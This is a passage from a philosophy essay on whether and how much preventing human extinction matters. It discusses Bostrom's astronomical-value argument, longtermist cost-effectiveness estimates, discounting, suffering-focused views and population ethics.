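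I suspect most people would prefer the long future, though this is weak evidence against the sum.

Intuitions about two hundred trillion simultaneous lives are hard to trust, and a century that ends in extinction sounds frightening even though nobody's life goes badly in the example.

The two concerns differ more clearly if humankind is replaced. Suppose everyone now alive freely decides to have no children, and the last of them die old and content. Beings from another star then settle the Earth, which they would not have done if people still lived here. They are as numerous as our descendants would have been, and happier. If only the sum matters, this is an improvement, even though it is an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. Concern for the sum is therefore concern for good lives rather than for humankind, which matters because it may be the only source of them. It is hard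 to see why an impersonal concern should count only human lives.

For someone who cares about humankind itself, the replacement involves a loss, but how much depends on what humankind is. Finneron-Burns points out that if humanity consists in certain capabilities rather than a species, it could continue without any humans. Newcomers with art, science and moral understanding would then count as humanity, even if they had never heard of us. On Adams's view, being replaced by newcomers who had never heard of us would be a serious loss, because nothing would connect their history to ours. The loss would be smaller if they found our libraries and continued our physics and music. Scheffler, as quoted by Crocker (2021), holds that what matters to us is the continuation of "the causal and temporal chain of generations", which even respectful newcomers would not continue. Crocker doubts that the familiar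 causal links are so important, and argues that Scheffler's own reasons should lead us to care about successors connected to us in much stranger ways.

Frick gave a contrary example in which human generations follow one another with no knowledge that earlier ones existed, so that each starts from scratch. The species survives, but he thought much of what we mean by "humanity" is gone. Finneron-Burns adds a virus that removes everyone's ability to reason. If the victims are numerous and happy enough, the sum of happiness need not fall, but she thinks many people would say that humanity had ended. A defender of the sum can reply that a good life includes knowledge and achievement as well as happiness, so the virus makes each life worse. However, a large enough number of these diminished lives would still make up the difference. In an abstract that Queen's University posted, Owen Clifton makes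 the similar objection that losing a utopian future seems terrible and losing a dystopian one does not, although the dystopia may contain more happiness.

### Adding humanity's value to the sum

The obvious response to these cases is to count both the good lives that extinction prevents and the business it leaves unfinished. Knutzen thinks it plausible that both are part of why extinction is bad. Bostrom's argument would then keep its astronomical sum and add a term for the unfinished business.

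In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo (2024) argues that we have no principled way to decide how large the extra term is. He begins with a future in which people go on being born for ever but every life is miserable. Extinction would clearly be better, so humanity's own value cannot outweigh unlimited misery. A future in which every life is barely worth living would be better than extinction, but he takes one in which every life falls just short of being worth living to be worse than extinction. Changing one life at a time would turn the better future into the worse one.

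Halfway along the sequence, the good and bad lives cancel out. If humanity has value of its own, this future should still be better than extinction. Fanciullo argues that if making one more life bad leaves the future no better than extinction, then humanity's value amounts to no more than the difference between one barely good life and one barely bad one. If the future is still better than extinction, it must stop being better at some later point, and any point we choose seems arbitrary.

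Fanciullo considers the reply that some of these futures are neither better nor worse than extinction, nor exactly as good. Very different things can be related in this way. Perhaps neither Einstein nor Bach was the greater genius, and one more good paper by Einstein would not have made him the greater. But the last future in the series is definitely worse than extinction, so there must still be a first one that is, and we are no better able to identify it. Fanciullo prefers to count welfare alone, though he grants that humanity might have this further value and that we might be unable to tell how much.

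The charge of arbitrariness is not very strong by itself. Anyone who recognises two kinds of value will often be unable to say at what point one begins to outweigh the other. We cannot say how many ruined holidays would be as bad as the loss of a great painting, but few people conclude from this that paintings have no value beyond the pleasure they give.

Fanciullo's other charge, that humanity's value might be negligible, also overlooks the possibility that humanity has great value when its members' lives are good on the whole and none otherwise. This value could increase gradually from zero as lives improve. It would then rarely change *whether* a future is better than extinction, but it could greatly change *by how much*. That amount matters a great deal to someone deciding how much to give up for a small cut in risk, though not to someone choosing between a certain future and certain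 extinction.

So the size of humanity's value matters for Bostrom's argument. Let $W$ be the value of the future lives and $H$ the value of humanity itself, both measured in lives saved. A policy that reduces the probability of extinction by $d$ then has an expected value of

$$d \times (W + H),$$

leaving aside the people alive today. With Bostrom's conservative figures, $W = 10^{16}$ and $d = 10^{-8}$, the future lives contribute the familiar hundred million. If humanity's own value equals that of saving all eight billion people now alive, which is surely a generous tribute, it contributes 80. To contribute as much as the future lives, it would have to be worth more than a million times the present population. With any smaller value than that, the sum does most of the work.

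Someone who sees no value in adding happy people to the world would leave out $W$. For the same tiny cut in risk to match the certain rescue of a million people, $H$ would then have to be worth $10^{14}$ lives, or 12,500 times the present population. This implies that it would be better to let a hundred trillion strangers on other planets die than to let humankind end in the peaceful extinction in which people stop having children. Neither Adams nor Frick committed himself to anything like that, and it goes far beyond what most people who love humanity would accept.

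The result is less discouraging if we can reduce the risk by more, such as a whole percentage point. If $H$ is eight billion lives, humanity's own value then adds as much to the case for preventing extinction as the lives of everyone now alive. But the two together still do not make preventing extinction dominant.

One could instead hold that humanity's survival outranks any number of individual lives, at least when future lives would be good. Preventing extinction would then take priority over other goals without any calculation. But the slightest reduction in extinction risk would also be better than certainly saving a billion people, whatever the evidence about the size of the future. This is more extreme than Bostrom's position, and the comparison with works of art does not support it, because we do not think that a minute chance of saving the Sphinx is worth more than any number of lives.

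A more promising way to get a large $H$ is to let humanity's value build up over time. If each year of its flourishing is worth 100,000 lives, which does not sound absurd, a billion years are worth $10^{14}$. Dominance would then depend on how long humanity lasts and not on how many people there are. But this assumes that the billionth year of human history adds as much as the first. The comparison with a painting does not support that assumption, because learning that a painting could last twice as long does not make it twice as important to save it from the fire.

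## The size and sign of future value

Bostrom's argument depends mostly on the total value of future lives, which is their number multiplied by their average value. The number may be so large that even huge errors in estimating it would not change the conclusion. But if the average value is negative, a larger future is worse.

### How many lives to expect

Bostrom's totals of $10^{16}$ and $10^{52}$ lives are estimates of how many people the future could hold. In *How many lives does the future hold?*, Newberry (2021) tried to estimate how many we should expect. For each of several scenarios, he multiplied the time humanity would last by the number of people who would live in each century.

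Newberry's estimate for the Earth starts with the risk from natural disasters. Our species has survived for over 200,000 years, which would be surprising if such disasters often threatened to wipe it out. Newberry cites researchers who infer from this that the natural risk of extinction is probably below 1 in 87,000 per year. Mammal species typically last between one and ten million years, and he assumes a million years, or $10^4$ centuries. For population he uses the United Nations projection of about 11 billion people in 2100. If each lives for a century, that makes about $10^{10}$ lives per century and $10^{14}$ in all, a thousand times the number of people who have ever lived.

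Humanity might also destroy itself. Newberry reports estimates of between 1 and 20 per cent for the chance of extinction in the next hundred years, but he thinks this risk has little effect on humanity's expected lifespan. It removes at most a million years, whereas a humanity that learned to protect itself might last a billion. This reasoning holds only if the danger passes. If the risk stayed at 1 per cent per century, humanity would last about 100 centuries on average, and the expected number of lives would be only $10^{12}$.

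In space, the main limit on population is energy. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much power as reaches the Earth, so Newberry multiplies the Earth's population by two billion to estimate the capacity of the Solar System. For the Milky Way, he multiplies again by the number of stars and allows for trillions of years, since stars will keep forming for about ten trillion years. Like Bostrom, he also considers digital minds. He assumes that each would need about 20 watts, like a human brain, and that 1 per cent of the available sunlight would power them.

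*The Case for Strong Longtermism*, by Greaves and MacAskill, uses six of his scenarios:

| Scenario | Duration in centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | $10^4$ | $10^{10}$ | $10^{14}$ |
| Earth, digital minds | $10^4$ | $10^{14}$ | $10^{18}$ |
| Solar System | $10^8$ | $10^{19}$ | $10^{27}$ |
| Solar System, digital minds | $10^7$ | $10^{23}$ | $10^{30}$ |
| Milky Way | $10^{11}$ | $10^{25}$ | $10^{36}$ |
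| Milky Way, digital minds | $10^{11}$ | $10^{34}$ | $10^{45}$ |

Newberry's biological figure for the Milky Way seems to contain a slip. He says he multiplied the Solar System's capacity by the number of stars in the galaxy, which he puts at $10^{11}$. That gives $10^{30}$ lives per century, not $10^{25}$, and a total of $10^{41}$. As with Bostrom's slip, the correction strengthens the conclusion.

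The expected number of lives depends mostly on the largest scenarios, even if they are very unlikely. Suppose someone is 99.99 per cent confident that humanity will stay on Earth and gives the remaining 0.01 per cent to the biological Milky Way scenario, with its $10^{36}$ lives. The expected number is then

$$0.9999 \times 10^{14} + 0.0001 \times 10^{36} \approx 10^{14} + 10^{32}.$$

The scenario that this person thinks almost certain contributes about one part in $10^{18}$ of the total. Pessimism changes the total much less than optimism does. Greaves and MacAskill point out that a 50 per cent chance of no future people only halves the expected number, whereas a 1 per cent chance of a future ten thousand times as populous makes it about a hundred times larger.

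The Doomsday Argument seems to rule out such totals without any astronomy, but it involves the same contrast between the average and the likely outcome. If everyone who will ever live stood in a line in order of birth, you would be unlikely to be in the first tiny fraction of it. So if about 100 billion people came before you, there are probably not $10^{36}$ to come. Newberry regards this argument as highly contentious. One reply is that you were more likely to exist if more people exist, which exactly cancels the effect. He also points out that the argument implies an infinite expected number of people, given infinite time. If your place in the line is random, the chance that the whole line is more than $k$ times as long as the part up to you is $1/k$. There is then a 50% chance that the total is under 200 billion. But each further doubling of the total adds the same amount to the average,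 so if the total has no upper limit, the average is infinite.

Greaves and MacAskill think that any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future lives is at least $10^{24}$. A one-in-a-trillion chance of the biological Milky Way scenario is enough to reach that figure. Because they too worry that such remote possibilities might account for the whole result, they repeat their calculations with a low estimate of $10^{18}$ and a restricted estimate of $10^{14}$, which leaves out space settlement and digital minds. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) also reach $10^{14}$, but from a 0.1 per cent chance that ten billion people will live in each century for a billion years.

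### Strong longtermism and the cost of saving a life

Greaves and MacAskill use these estimates to defend axiological strong longtermism, a claim about which options are better. It has two clauses, both about the most important decisions that people face today:

1. Every option that is close to the best overall is close to the best for the far future.
2. Every option that is close to the best overall does much more good in the far future than in the near future.

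The far future here means the time starting surprisingly long from now, say in a hundred years. The decisions in question are how a society or an individual should spend money when any cause is open to them, and which career a person should choose. The benefit of each option is measured against wasting the money or time.

Both clauses follow if the best available far-future benefits are many times greater than the best near-future ones. Suppose no option does more than 1 unit of good in the near future, and some option does 1,000 units in the far future without harming anyone in the near future. Any option within 10 per cent of the best overall must then do at least 900 units of good, at least 899 of them in the far future. The first clause also requires setting aside options that do net harm in the near future. None of this implies that near-future benefits, such as saving a child from malaria,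 are small in themselves.

"The Case for Strong Longtermism" uses insecticide-treated bed nets, which protect sleepers from malaria-carrying mosquitoes, as its standard for doing good in the near future. The 2021 working paper estimates that these nets save a life for about \$4,000, or 0.025 lives per \$100. The paper later became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad.

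They compare this with a search for any undiscovered asteroids more than 10 kilometres across, at a cost of \$1.2 billion. The chance that one of these will hit the Earth in the next century is about 1 in 150 million. Greaves and MacAskill assume that such an impact would have a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction, and that a warning would let us cut that chance by a twentieth. The search then reduces the risk of extinction by

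$$\frac{1}{150 \text{ million}} \times \frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{20} = \frac{1}{300 \text{ billion}}.$$

With $10^{24}$ expected lives, this is worth about $3 \times 10^{12}$ lives, or about 300,000 for each \$100, the figure also given in the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper. That is more than ten million times as many as the nets save for the same money. But the search matches the nets only if the expected number of future lives is about $9 \times 10^{16}$, 900 times the restricted estimate, so someone who gives no credence to space settlement or digital minds should probably buy nets instead of funding the search.

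The asteroid inputs come from Newberry's *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* (2021), which gives a much more favourable figure for the Earth alone, just under \$1,800 per life. His figure is lower because he treats 1 in 150 million as the chance of extinction itself and assumes that the search could reduce it to nearly zero. With the two extra factors of 1/100 and 1/20, it becomes \$3.6 million per life.

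Greaves and MacAskill make similar estimates for three other projects. The results, in lives per \$100, are:

| Project | $10^{24}$ expected lives | $10^{18}$ | $10^{14}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Past asteroid detection | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Stronger health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

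The last column matters most to anyone who distrusts the larger scenarios, and only two of its entries are above 0.025. One of these, for past asteroid detection, is based on a cost of \$71 million. Newberry puts the cost to date at about \$600 million, which would reduce the entry from 0.05 to about 0.006, below the nets.

That leaves AI safety, by which Greaves and MacAskill mean work to ensure that very capable AI systems do what people intend. They assume at least a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction in the next century, and they estimate that \$1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1 per cent of such catastrophes. They acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence for these estimates. If both the risk and the share prevented were 0.001 per cent, the result would be reversed, because \$100 would save only 0.001 lives in expectation,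 given $10^{14}$ future lives. They consider that combination unreasonable but accept that the matter is contentious. Without large futures, the case for strong longtermism depends on a judgement about AI, and nobody has the kind of evidence for it that we have for bed nets.

The comparison also leaves out any long-run effects of the nets. A child who survives malaria may have children and grandchildren. Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden, whose chapter is summarised in Tremlett's *Summary thread* (2025), argue that such effects are crucial. If a disaster kills 10 per cent of people and the population never recovers, the number of people who live later may also be 10 per cent lower. Preventing the disaster would then save as many future lives per present life saved as preventing extinction. So preventing extinction has a special claim on our money only if populations at least partly recover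 from smaller losses, and Alexandrie and Eden find that this recovery is not guaranteed in standard population models.

Each \$100 spent on nets saves about 3 parts in a trillion of the present population. If the population never made up for lost lives, the same share of $10^{24}$ future lives would be 3 trillion, which is more than AI safety is estimated to achieve. Newberry's totals do assume recovery, because in his scenarios people eventually fill whatever space and energy they have. That seems a reasonable guess, but even a one in ten million chance that a lost life is never made up would put the nets level with further asteroid detection. AI safety would stay ahead unless that chance reached about a third. If Alexandrie and Eden are right, strong longtermism might still be true, since nearly all the good done by the nets would lie in the far future, but reducing existential risk would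 lose much of its priority.

It also does not follow that society should spend without limit on the far future. Greaves and MacAskill say their argument depends on how little people now spend on it. They are unsure whether strong longtermism would still hold if a tenth of the world's income already went to the best projects for improving the far future. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, likewise distinguish the minimal longtermism that the standard arguments establish from a more expansive kind.

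### Whether the expected future is good

All these calculations assume that future lives are good on average. Most people today are probably glad to be alive, but that does not settle the matter, because the largest scenarios determine the sign of the expected value as well as its size. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance of $10^{14}$ happy human lives, and a 1 per cent chance of $10^{30}$ digital minds whose lives are each a thousandth as bad as a human life is good. The expected total is then about $-10^{25}$, even though the future will almost certainly be happy. We most need to know how life would go for beings quite unlike us, and human happiness today is weak evidence about that.

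The usual case for optimism rests on people's motives. People try to improve their own lives and often try to help others, while very few want suffering for its own sake. As they gain knowledge and wealth, they should get better at achieving what they want, and they may notice and correct their moral mistakes. This gives some reason to expect more good than bad. But people can cause immense suffering without wanting any of it. Factory farming is the obvious example, since it arose because people wanted cheap meat and had the technology to produce it.

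Heather Browning and Walter Veit argue that longtermists have been wrong to consider almost only humans. Humans kill more animals each year than the number of humans who have ever existed. They think animal welfare is likely to dominate the calculation of the future's value unless it counts for implausibly little. But the badness of many animal lives doesn't by itself make human extinction better, because wild animals would outlive us and only a species like ours could ever help them. Farmed animals would not outlive us, so their suffering counts more directly against our survival, at least for as long as we farm them.

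Digital minds raise a similar problem on a larger scale. They might be designed to enjoy their work, or they might be cheap labour whose interests nobody protects. They might also have no experiences at all, in which case the largest totals in Newberry's scenarios would count beings with no welfare. Greaves and MacAskill note that a future in which an AI system or an authoritarian ruler settles the stars with a vast workforce could be as populous as a good one.

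### Suffering that nothing can outweigh

We have so far assumed that enough happiness can always make up for suffering. *The weight of suffering* (Mogensen 2022) examines an argument that if a life contains enough suffering, creating it makes the world worse, however many happy lives we create alongside it. Mogensen calls this view lexical threshold negative utilitarianism.

Two of the premises are intuitive judgements about populations. One is that enough lives that are barely not worth living can outweigh any number of excellent lives. The other is that some number of lives of unrelieved torture is worse than *any* number of barely bad lives. Southan explains in a *Summary* of the paper that the second judgement, combined with general principles about betterness, implies a stronger one, that a single tortured life can be worse than any number of barely bad ones.

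By the first judgement, some number $m$ of barely bad lives would outweigh a billion happy lives, so a world with both groups would be worse than an empty one. By the strengthened second judgement, one tortured life is worse than those $m$ lives, so replacing the $m$ lives with the tortured one makes the world even worse. A world with a billion happy lives and one tortured life is therefore worse than an empty one, and the same reasoning applies to any number of happy lives.

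On this view, the future's size counts against its value, because having more people makes it more certain that some will suffer beyond the threshold. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on the weight of suffering* quotes Mogensen as saying that the view's greatest drawback is that it seems to make extinction desirable. He finds the view counterintuitive but sees no easy way to avoid it.

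One way to avoid this conclusion is to set the threshold at a depth of misery that may never occur, though this becomes less reassuring as the expected number of lives grows. Another is to give up the principle that any two populations are comparable in value. The argument then supports only a weaker view, on which some *number* of tortured lives outweighs any amount of happiness. If that number is ten billion, a future of $10^{24}$ people would reach it even if only one life in a hundred trillion were tortured.

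The remaining options are to reject one of the two judgements. One might hold that enough barely bad lives are worse than a world of torture, which most people find repugnant. Or one might hold that a single sufficiently good life can outweigh any number of barely bad ones. This second option has wide implications because, as Southan notes, most wild animals die soon after birth and may well have barely bad lives. No number of those lives would then outweigh one excellent human life.

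In *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering*, Vinding argues more directly for a similar priority. Some people in extreme agony judge that nothing could outweigh it, and he thinks we should side with them, even if the judgement lasts only a moment. But the same person may decide a year later that life was worth the agony, and it is unclear why the earlier judgement should always prevail, though the later one may also be a poor guide because the memory of pain fades.

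The sign of the future's expected value therefore depends on how much weight suffering should have as well as on what will happen, so better forecasts alone could not settle it. None of this shows that the expected value is negative.

### What follows if the sign is negative

If the expected value of survival is negative, reducing the risk of extinction does harm in the long run, and we must weigh that harm against the lives it saves today. An essay from the Sentience Institute says the priority of extinction risk rests on the assumption that human survival and expansion into space have a highly positive expected value.

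This also undermines maxipok, even though Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe covers terrible futures as well as extinction. Suppose that extinction has a value of 0 and that, if humanity survives, there is a 90 per cent chance of a flourishing future worth 100 and a 10 per cent chance of a dystopia worth −1,000. Survival then has an expected value of −10. Moving one percentage point of probability from extinction to survival lowers expected value by 0.1, but it counts as an improvement under maxipok because it raises the chance of a flourishing future. Moving one percentage point from dystopia to flourishing raises expected value by 11.

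A pessimist about the value of the future can still think that the far future matters most. Greaves and colleagues argue that people who hold pessimistic views, or who give bad lives more weight than good ones, should focus on influencing what kind of civilisation lasts instead of preventing extinction. Pessimism also does not justify causing a catastrophe. Killing eight billion people would be an atrocity on nearly any theory of what we may do to others, and a judgement about the value of populations does not remove anyone's right not to be killed.

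### Discounting later lives

Even a vast and good future will count for little if later lives matter less. Economists usually discount future money, for the sensible reason that people will probably be richer and an extra pound will do less for them. *Pure time preference*, by contrast, means giving less weight to a benefit simply because it comes later, even when the recipient gains just as much.

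At a rate of 1 per cent a year, a life in 1,000 years counts for

$$\frac{1}{1.01^{1000}} \approx \frac{1}{21{,}000}$$

of a life today. Because an endless steady future is worth only about a century at this rate, the whole future of the Earth, with $10^{10}$ lives per century, is worth about $10^{10}$ present lives, however long it lasts. Space settlement adds almost nothing. If digital minds fill the Milky Way 10,000 years from now, with $10^{34}$ lives in every century after that, they are together worth less than a billionth of one life today.

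On these weights, \$100 spent on AI safety secures only about 0.01 future lives, so spending it on bed nets does more good. Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest positive discount rate would defeat their argument.

Discounting for the chance of extinction uses nearly the same arithmetic. If humanity has a 1 per cent chance of dying out each year, the chance that anyone is alive in 1,000 years is about 1 in 23,000, so we should value a benefit to people then correspondingly less. But this discount reflects doubt about whether those people will exist, without treating their lives as less important if they do, and it shrinks if we make the world safer. Newberry's estimates of how long humanity will last already allow for some risk of extinction, so applying a further discount for that risk would count it twice.

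The main argument against pure time preference is that it seems arbitrary. Greaves and colleagues ask whether you should save one person from torture in ten years or two people from torture in a hundred years, if nothing else depends on the choice. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, the one person counts for 0.91 and the two together for 0.74, which implies that you should save the one. Most people find that hard to accept. The same rate implies, equally oddly, that someone in 1026 should have thought one neighbour's life worth 21,000 of ours.

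Greaves and MacAskill say that moral philosophers almost universally reject pure time preference. Economists are more divided. In one survey the paper cites, 38 per cent of academic economists with expertise on discounting agreed with a zero rate of pure time preference.

The best argument for a positive rate may be that we are entitled to care more about our contemporaries, just as we may care more about our friends. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that plausible views of this kind would discount the future steeply enough to matter. The argument also has little force against Bostrom, because impersonal concern excludes such ties. Nor does closeness fade by 1 per cent a year. People born in 3026 and 4026 are equally strangers to us, yet at that rate one person born in 3026 counts for as much as 21,000 people born in 4026.

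Another argument for discounting future welfare is that if every later generation counts equally and there are enough of them, a permanent improvement of almost any size could justify making the present generation very poor. A positive discount rate prevents this, but a limit on how much morality can demand of any one generation would also prevent it. Such a limit does not require us to believe that pain in 3026 is less bad than the same pain today.

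## Whether people who never exist are a loss

Bostrom counts the lives that extinction would prevent as a loss, even though the people who would have lived them will never exist to regret it. Those lives account for nearly all the value in his calculations. He assumes that value is lost when a good life is prevented. Without that assumption, the case for preventing extinction rests on the interests of people who exist anyway, along with any value that humankind has in itself.

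### How four views rank extinction

On the total view, one population is better than another if its sum of wellbeing is larger. On the average view, it is better if its wellbeing per person is higher, counting everyone who ever lives. On a critical-level view, we subtract a fixed amount, the critical level, from each person's wellbeing before summing, so adding a life that is barely worth living can make the world worse.

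The philosopher Jan Narveson took a different position, which *Neutrality about creating good lives* (Steele, 2022) gives as "morality favours making people happy, but is neutral about making happy people". The second half is the intuition of neutrality, that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. Few people would extend this neutrality to miserable lives. If a couple know that any child they conceive now will live for a few years in constant pain, it seems plainly bad to conceive one. The asymmetry is the combined view that creating bad lives makes the world worse but creating good lives does not make it better.

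Suppose ten people are alive, each with a wellbeing of 6 whatever happens. A wellbeing of 0 means a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. These ten might be the last people, or a hundred others might follow them. In a good future, all hundred have a wellbeing of 8. In a modest future, they all have 2. In a mixed future, 99 have 8 and one has −10.

| View | Extinction | Good future | Modest future | Mixed future |
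|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 60 | 860 | 260 | 842 |
| Average | 6 | 7.8 | 2.4 | 7.7 |
| Critical level of 3 | 30 | 530 | −70 | 512 |
| Neutrality with the asymmetry | (baseline) | neither better nor worse than extinction | neither better nor worse than extinction | worse than extinction |

On the total view, all three futures are better than extinction, and larger versions of them would be better still. On the average view, survival is an improvement only if later people are better off than earlier ones, and adding more of them soon makes little difference. A million newcomers at 8 would raise the average to just under 8, hardly higher than a hundred would. With the asymmetry, the good lives in a future don't make it better than extinction, but one miserable life is enough to make it worse. Since every realistic future contains some miserable lives, this view removes Bostrom's reason to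 prevent extinction and also gives a reason not to prevent it.

### The repugnant conclusion

The best-known objection to the total view is what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Ten billion people with excellent lives, each with a wellbeing of 100, have half the total wellbeing of two trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, each at 1. On the total view, the second population is therefore better. The same is true however good the first group's lives are, provided the second group is large enough.

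Most people find the repugnant conclusion hard to believe, but it has limited bearing on Bostrom's argument. It is about two populated futures, whereas he mainly needs to compare a flourishing future with an empty one. You can deny that two trillion drab lives are better than ten billion excellent ones and still think that $10^{16}$ excellent lives are far better than none. The objection is more damaging to his largest estimates, which could be enormous even if the lives they count were barely worth living.

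A critical-level view avoids this version of the repugnant conclusion, because lives at 1 fall below a critical level of 3 and so count against a population. But it also implies that creating five people in misery at −10 is better than creating a hundred mildly happy people at 2, because the five change the total by −65 and the hundred change it by −100. The average view has a similar fault. If everyone alive is in agony at −100, it counts adding people at −50 as an improvement, because they raise the average.

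Philosophers have proved several impossibility theorems, each showing that a short list of attractive principles about populations is inconsistent. Thomas (2016) suggests in *Topics in Population Ethics* that vagueness in what counts as better may weaken these results, and that some of them have little more force than the old puzzle about how many grains make a heap. Still, nobody has found a view without drawbacks. An implausible implication is a reason against the total view, but not a decisive one if every rival has such implications too.

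Ignoring people who might never exist does not solve the problem either. Beckstead imagines a choice between two long futures, one with about ten billion excellent lives in each generation and one with many more lives that are barely worth living. Nearly everyone in either future might never exist, so if such people don't count, we have no reason to choose the excellent lives.

### Narveson's argument

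Beckstead traces the main argument for neutrality to a paper that Narveson published in 1967. It has two premises:

1. One outcome is better than another only if it is better for someone.
2. Existing cannot be better for a person than never existing, because if she had never existed, there would have been nobody for that to be worse for.

It follows that having a happy child does not make the world better if it makes no difference to anyone else. Both premises are plausible. The first explains why a policy that benefits nobody seems to have nothing good about it.

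Beckstead objects that an equally good argument would show there is nothing bad about creating a child who will only suffer. If the child had never existed, there would have been nobody for whom that was better. So by the same reasoning, creating the child is not worse for anyone, and it doesn't make the world worse. Since this is surely false, something must be wrong with the argument.

One might try to restore the asymmetry by appealing to victims. A miserable child could complain about being created, whereas a happy child who is never conceived cannot complain about anything. Beckstead answers that a happy child who *is* conceived could say the opposite of a complaint, that she has a good life and is glad of it. He sees no reason why the value of an outcome should depend on its victims but not on its beneficiaries. (Complaints may matter more to what we owe each other, but that is a question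 about duty.)

Johann Frick and Jacob Nebel offer a newer defence, which Steele finds compelling. They argue that our reasons to give people wellbeing are conditional on those people existing, much as our reasons to keep promises are conditional on our having made them. You have no reason to make extra promises just so that you can keep them, but you do have a reason not to make a promise that you are bound to break, and creating a miserable child is like making such a promise. This gives the asymmetry a rationale that Narveson's argument could not provide, though it does not by itself make the asymmetry's verdicts about extinction easier to accept.

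Beckstead thinks we can keep what is attractive in Narveson's first premise by saying that an outcome is good only insofar as it is good for the people in it. This still prevents anything from counting as good if it is good for no one. But a happy life is good for the person who lives it, so adding one can make the world better even if existing is not better *for her* than never existing.

### Counting "extra" people for less

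Views that give less weight to "extra" people define them differently. They may be people who do not exist yet, who never will exist, whose existence depends on the choice at hand, or who exist in only one of the two outcomes being compared. Beckstead argues against all four versions, mostly by appealing to cases.

Beckstead starts with the case he considers the best against his own position. A philanthropist can pay for operations that restore the sight of ten blind people, or pay couples to have ten children they would not otherwise have had. The children would have sight and all the other goods of life, so if they count fully, paying the couples looks better. Beckstead admits that this conclusion is hard to believe.

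Other cases support his view. Suppose a woman could have either a child with a 99.99 per cent chance of a flourishing life and a 0.01 per cent chance of a life not worth living, or a child whose life would certainly be neutral, neither good nor bad for the child. A strict asymmetric view gives no weight to the flourishing life and full weight to the bad one, so it implies that she should choose the neutral life. For the same reason, ordinary parenthood would always risk a loss with no possible gain, at least as far as the child is concerned.

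In one case about extinction, everyone alive freely decides not to have children, which makes each of them slightly better off. Beckstead thinks this would be bad, but no view that ignores extra people can explain why. In another case, explorers reach a lifeless planet where very happy creatures will soon evolve if left alone, with a small risk that a few of them will have bad lives. On an asymmetric view, the explorers would do well to destroy the planet.

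Some of our dismay at the childless generation may be about the end of human history and culture rather than the loss of happy lives, and someone could share that dismay and still be neutral about whether extra people exist. The explorers' planet tests the premise more directly because it has no history or culture to lose, though intuitions about alien planets are probably less reliable.

A more moderate view gives extra people some weight, but less than others, and it is hard to choose how much. Parfit described two medical programmes, of which we can afford only one. One tests women during pregnancy and treats a condition that would leave the child they are carrying with a disability. The other tests women who plan to conceive and advises those with a different condition to wait two months, until the condition has passed. Each programme would lead to 1,000 fewer children with the disability.

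Waiting two months means conceiving a different child, so the second programme does not spare any particular child a disability. This is the non-identity problem, which also arose in Parfit's example of using up the world's resources. Most people think the two programmes are equally worthwhile. But if extra people count for a tenth as much as others, testing during pregnancy is better even if it prevents only 101 disabilities and the second programme prevents 1,000. Beckstead argues that extra people must count for at least 50 per cent as much as others to keep the programmes reasonably close in value. That weight is much too high to explain why the philanthropist should cure the blind.

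A low weight has further problems. If it applies to misery as well as happiness, it can be better to create a child in agony than to let an existing person suffer something much milder. If it applies only to happiness, a mostly happy future can count as bad. Suppose a life has a 95 per cent chance of being worth 100 and a 5 per cent chance of being worth −100. With a 5 per cent weight on happiness, its expected value is

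$$0.95 \times 100 \times 0.05 - 0.05 \times 100 = -0.25,$$

so it would be better not to create it.

Beckstead argues that a low weight would hardly weaken the case for the far future, given how many people it may contain. If future lives get only 1 per cent of full weight, the cut of $10^{-8}$ in extinction risk that Bostrom valued at a hundred million lives is still worth a million. This is right if the weight applies to good and bad lives alike. But if it applies only to good ones, a future in which 1 per cent of people are as badly off as the others are well off has a slightly negative total, and multiplying by $10^{16}$ makes it far more negative. A moderate asymmetric view is therefore a more serious threat to Bostrom's argument than the 1 per cent figure suggests, although it still implies Beckstead's conclusion about mostly happy futures.

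### Why neutrality is difficult to contain

In a 2022 review of William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, Kieran Setiya argued that if neutrality is right, longtermist arithmetic rests on a mistake and the truth is much closer to common sense. The essay *Puzzles for Everyone* replies that Setiya mentions the repugnant conclusion as a problem for the total view but mentions no problems for neutrality, such as its implication that a future utopia is no better than a barren rock.

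Neutrality also leads to contradictions if we take "neither better nor worse" to mean "equally good". Suppose we can add a person with wellbeing 4, add the same person with wellbeing 5, or add nobody. If adding her is always as good as not adding her, then her having 4 is as good as her having 5, which is false.

Suppose instead that we ignore anyone who exists in only one of the two outcomes we are comparing. Ann has a wellbeing of 3 and Ben has 4. If we add Cal, who has 1, the outcome is exactly as good as before. Now suppose we make all three equal at 3. This raises the total from 8 to 9 and removes the inequality, so it seems an improvement. But the result is worse than the original outcome without Cal, because Ann still has 3, Ben has dropped from 4 to 3, and we ignore Cal. This violates transitivity, the principle that if one outcome is at least as good as a second, and the second is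 at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.

The philosopher John Broome, whose work Steele builds on, concluded that a neutral addition must make the new outcome incommensurable with the old one, meaning neither better, nor worse, nor equally good. This prevents the contradiction, but it also means that the outcome with three people at 3 is not worse than the start, even though Ben has lost and nobody who existed at the start has gained. Cal's existence has, in effect, cancelled Ben's loss. Broome called neutrality "greedy" because adding people can cancel good and bad changes in the lives of others. Climate change, for example, will probably greatly affect how many people exist. If that effect is neutral, Broome thought, we would have to conclude that climate change is probably not bad.

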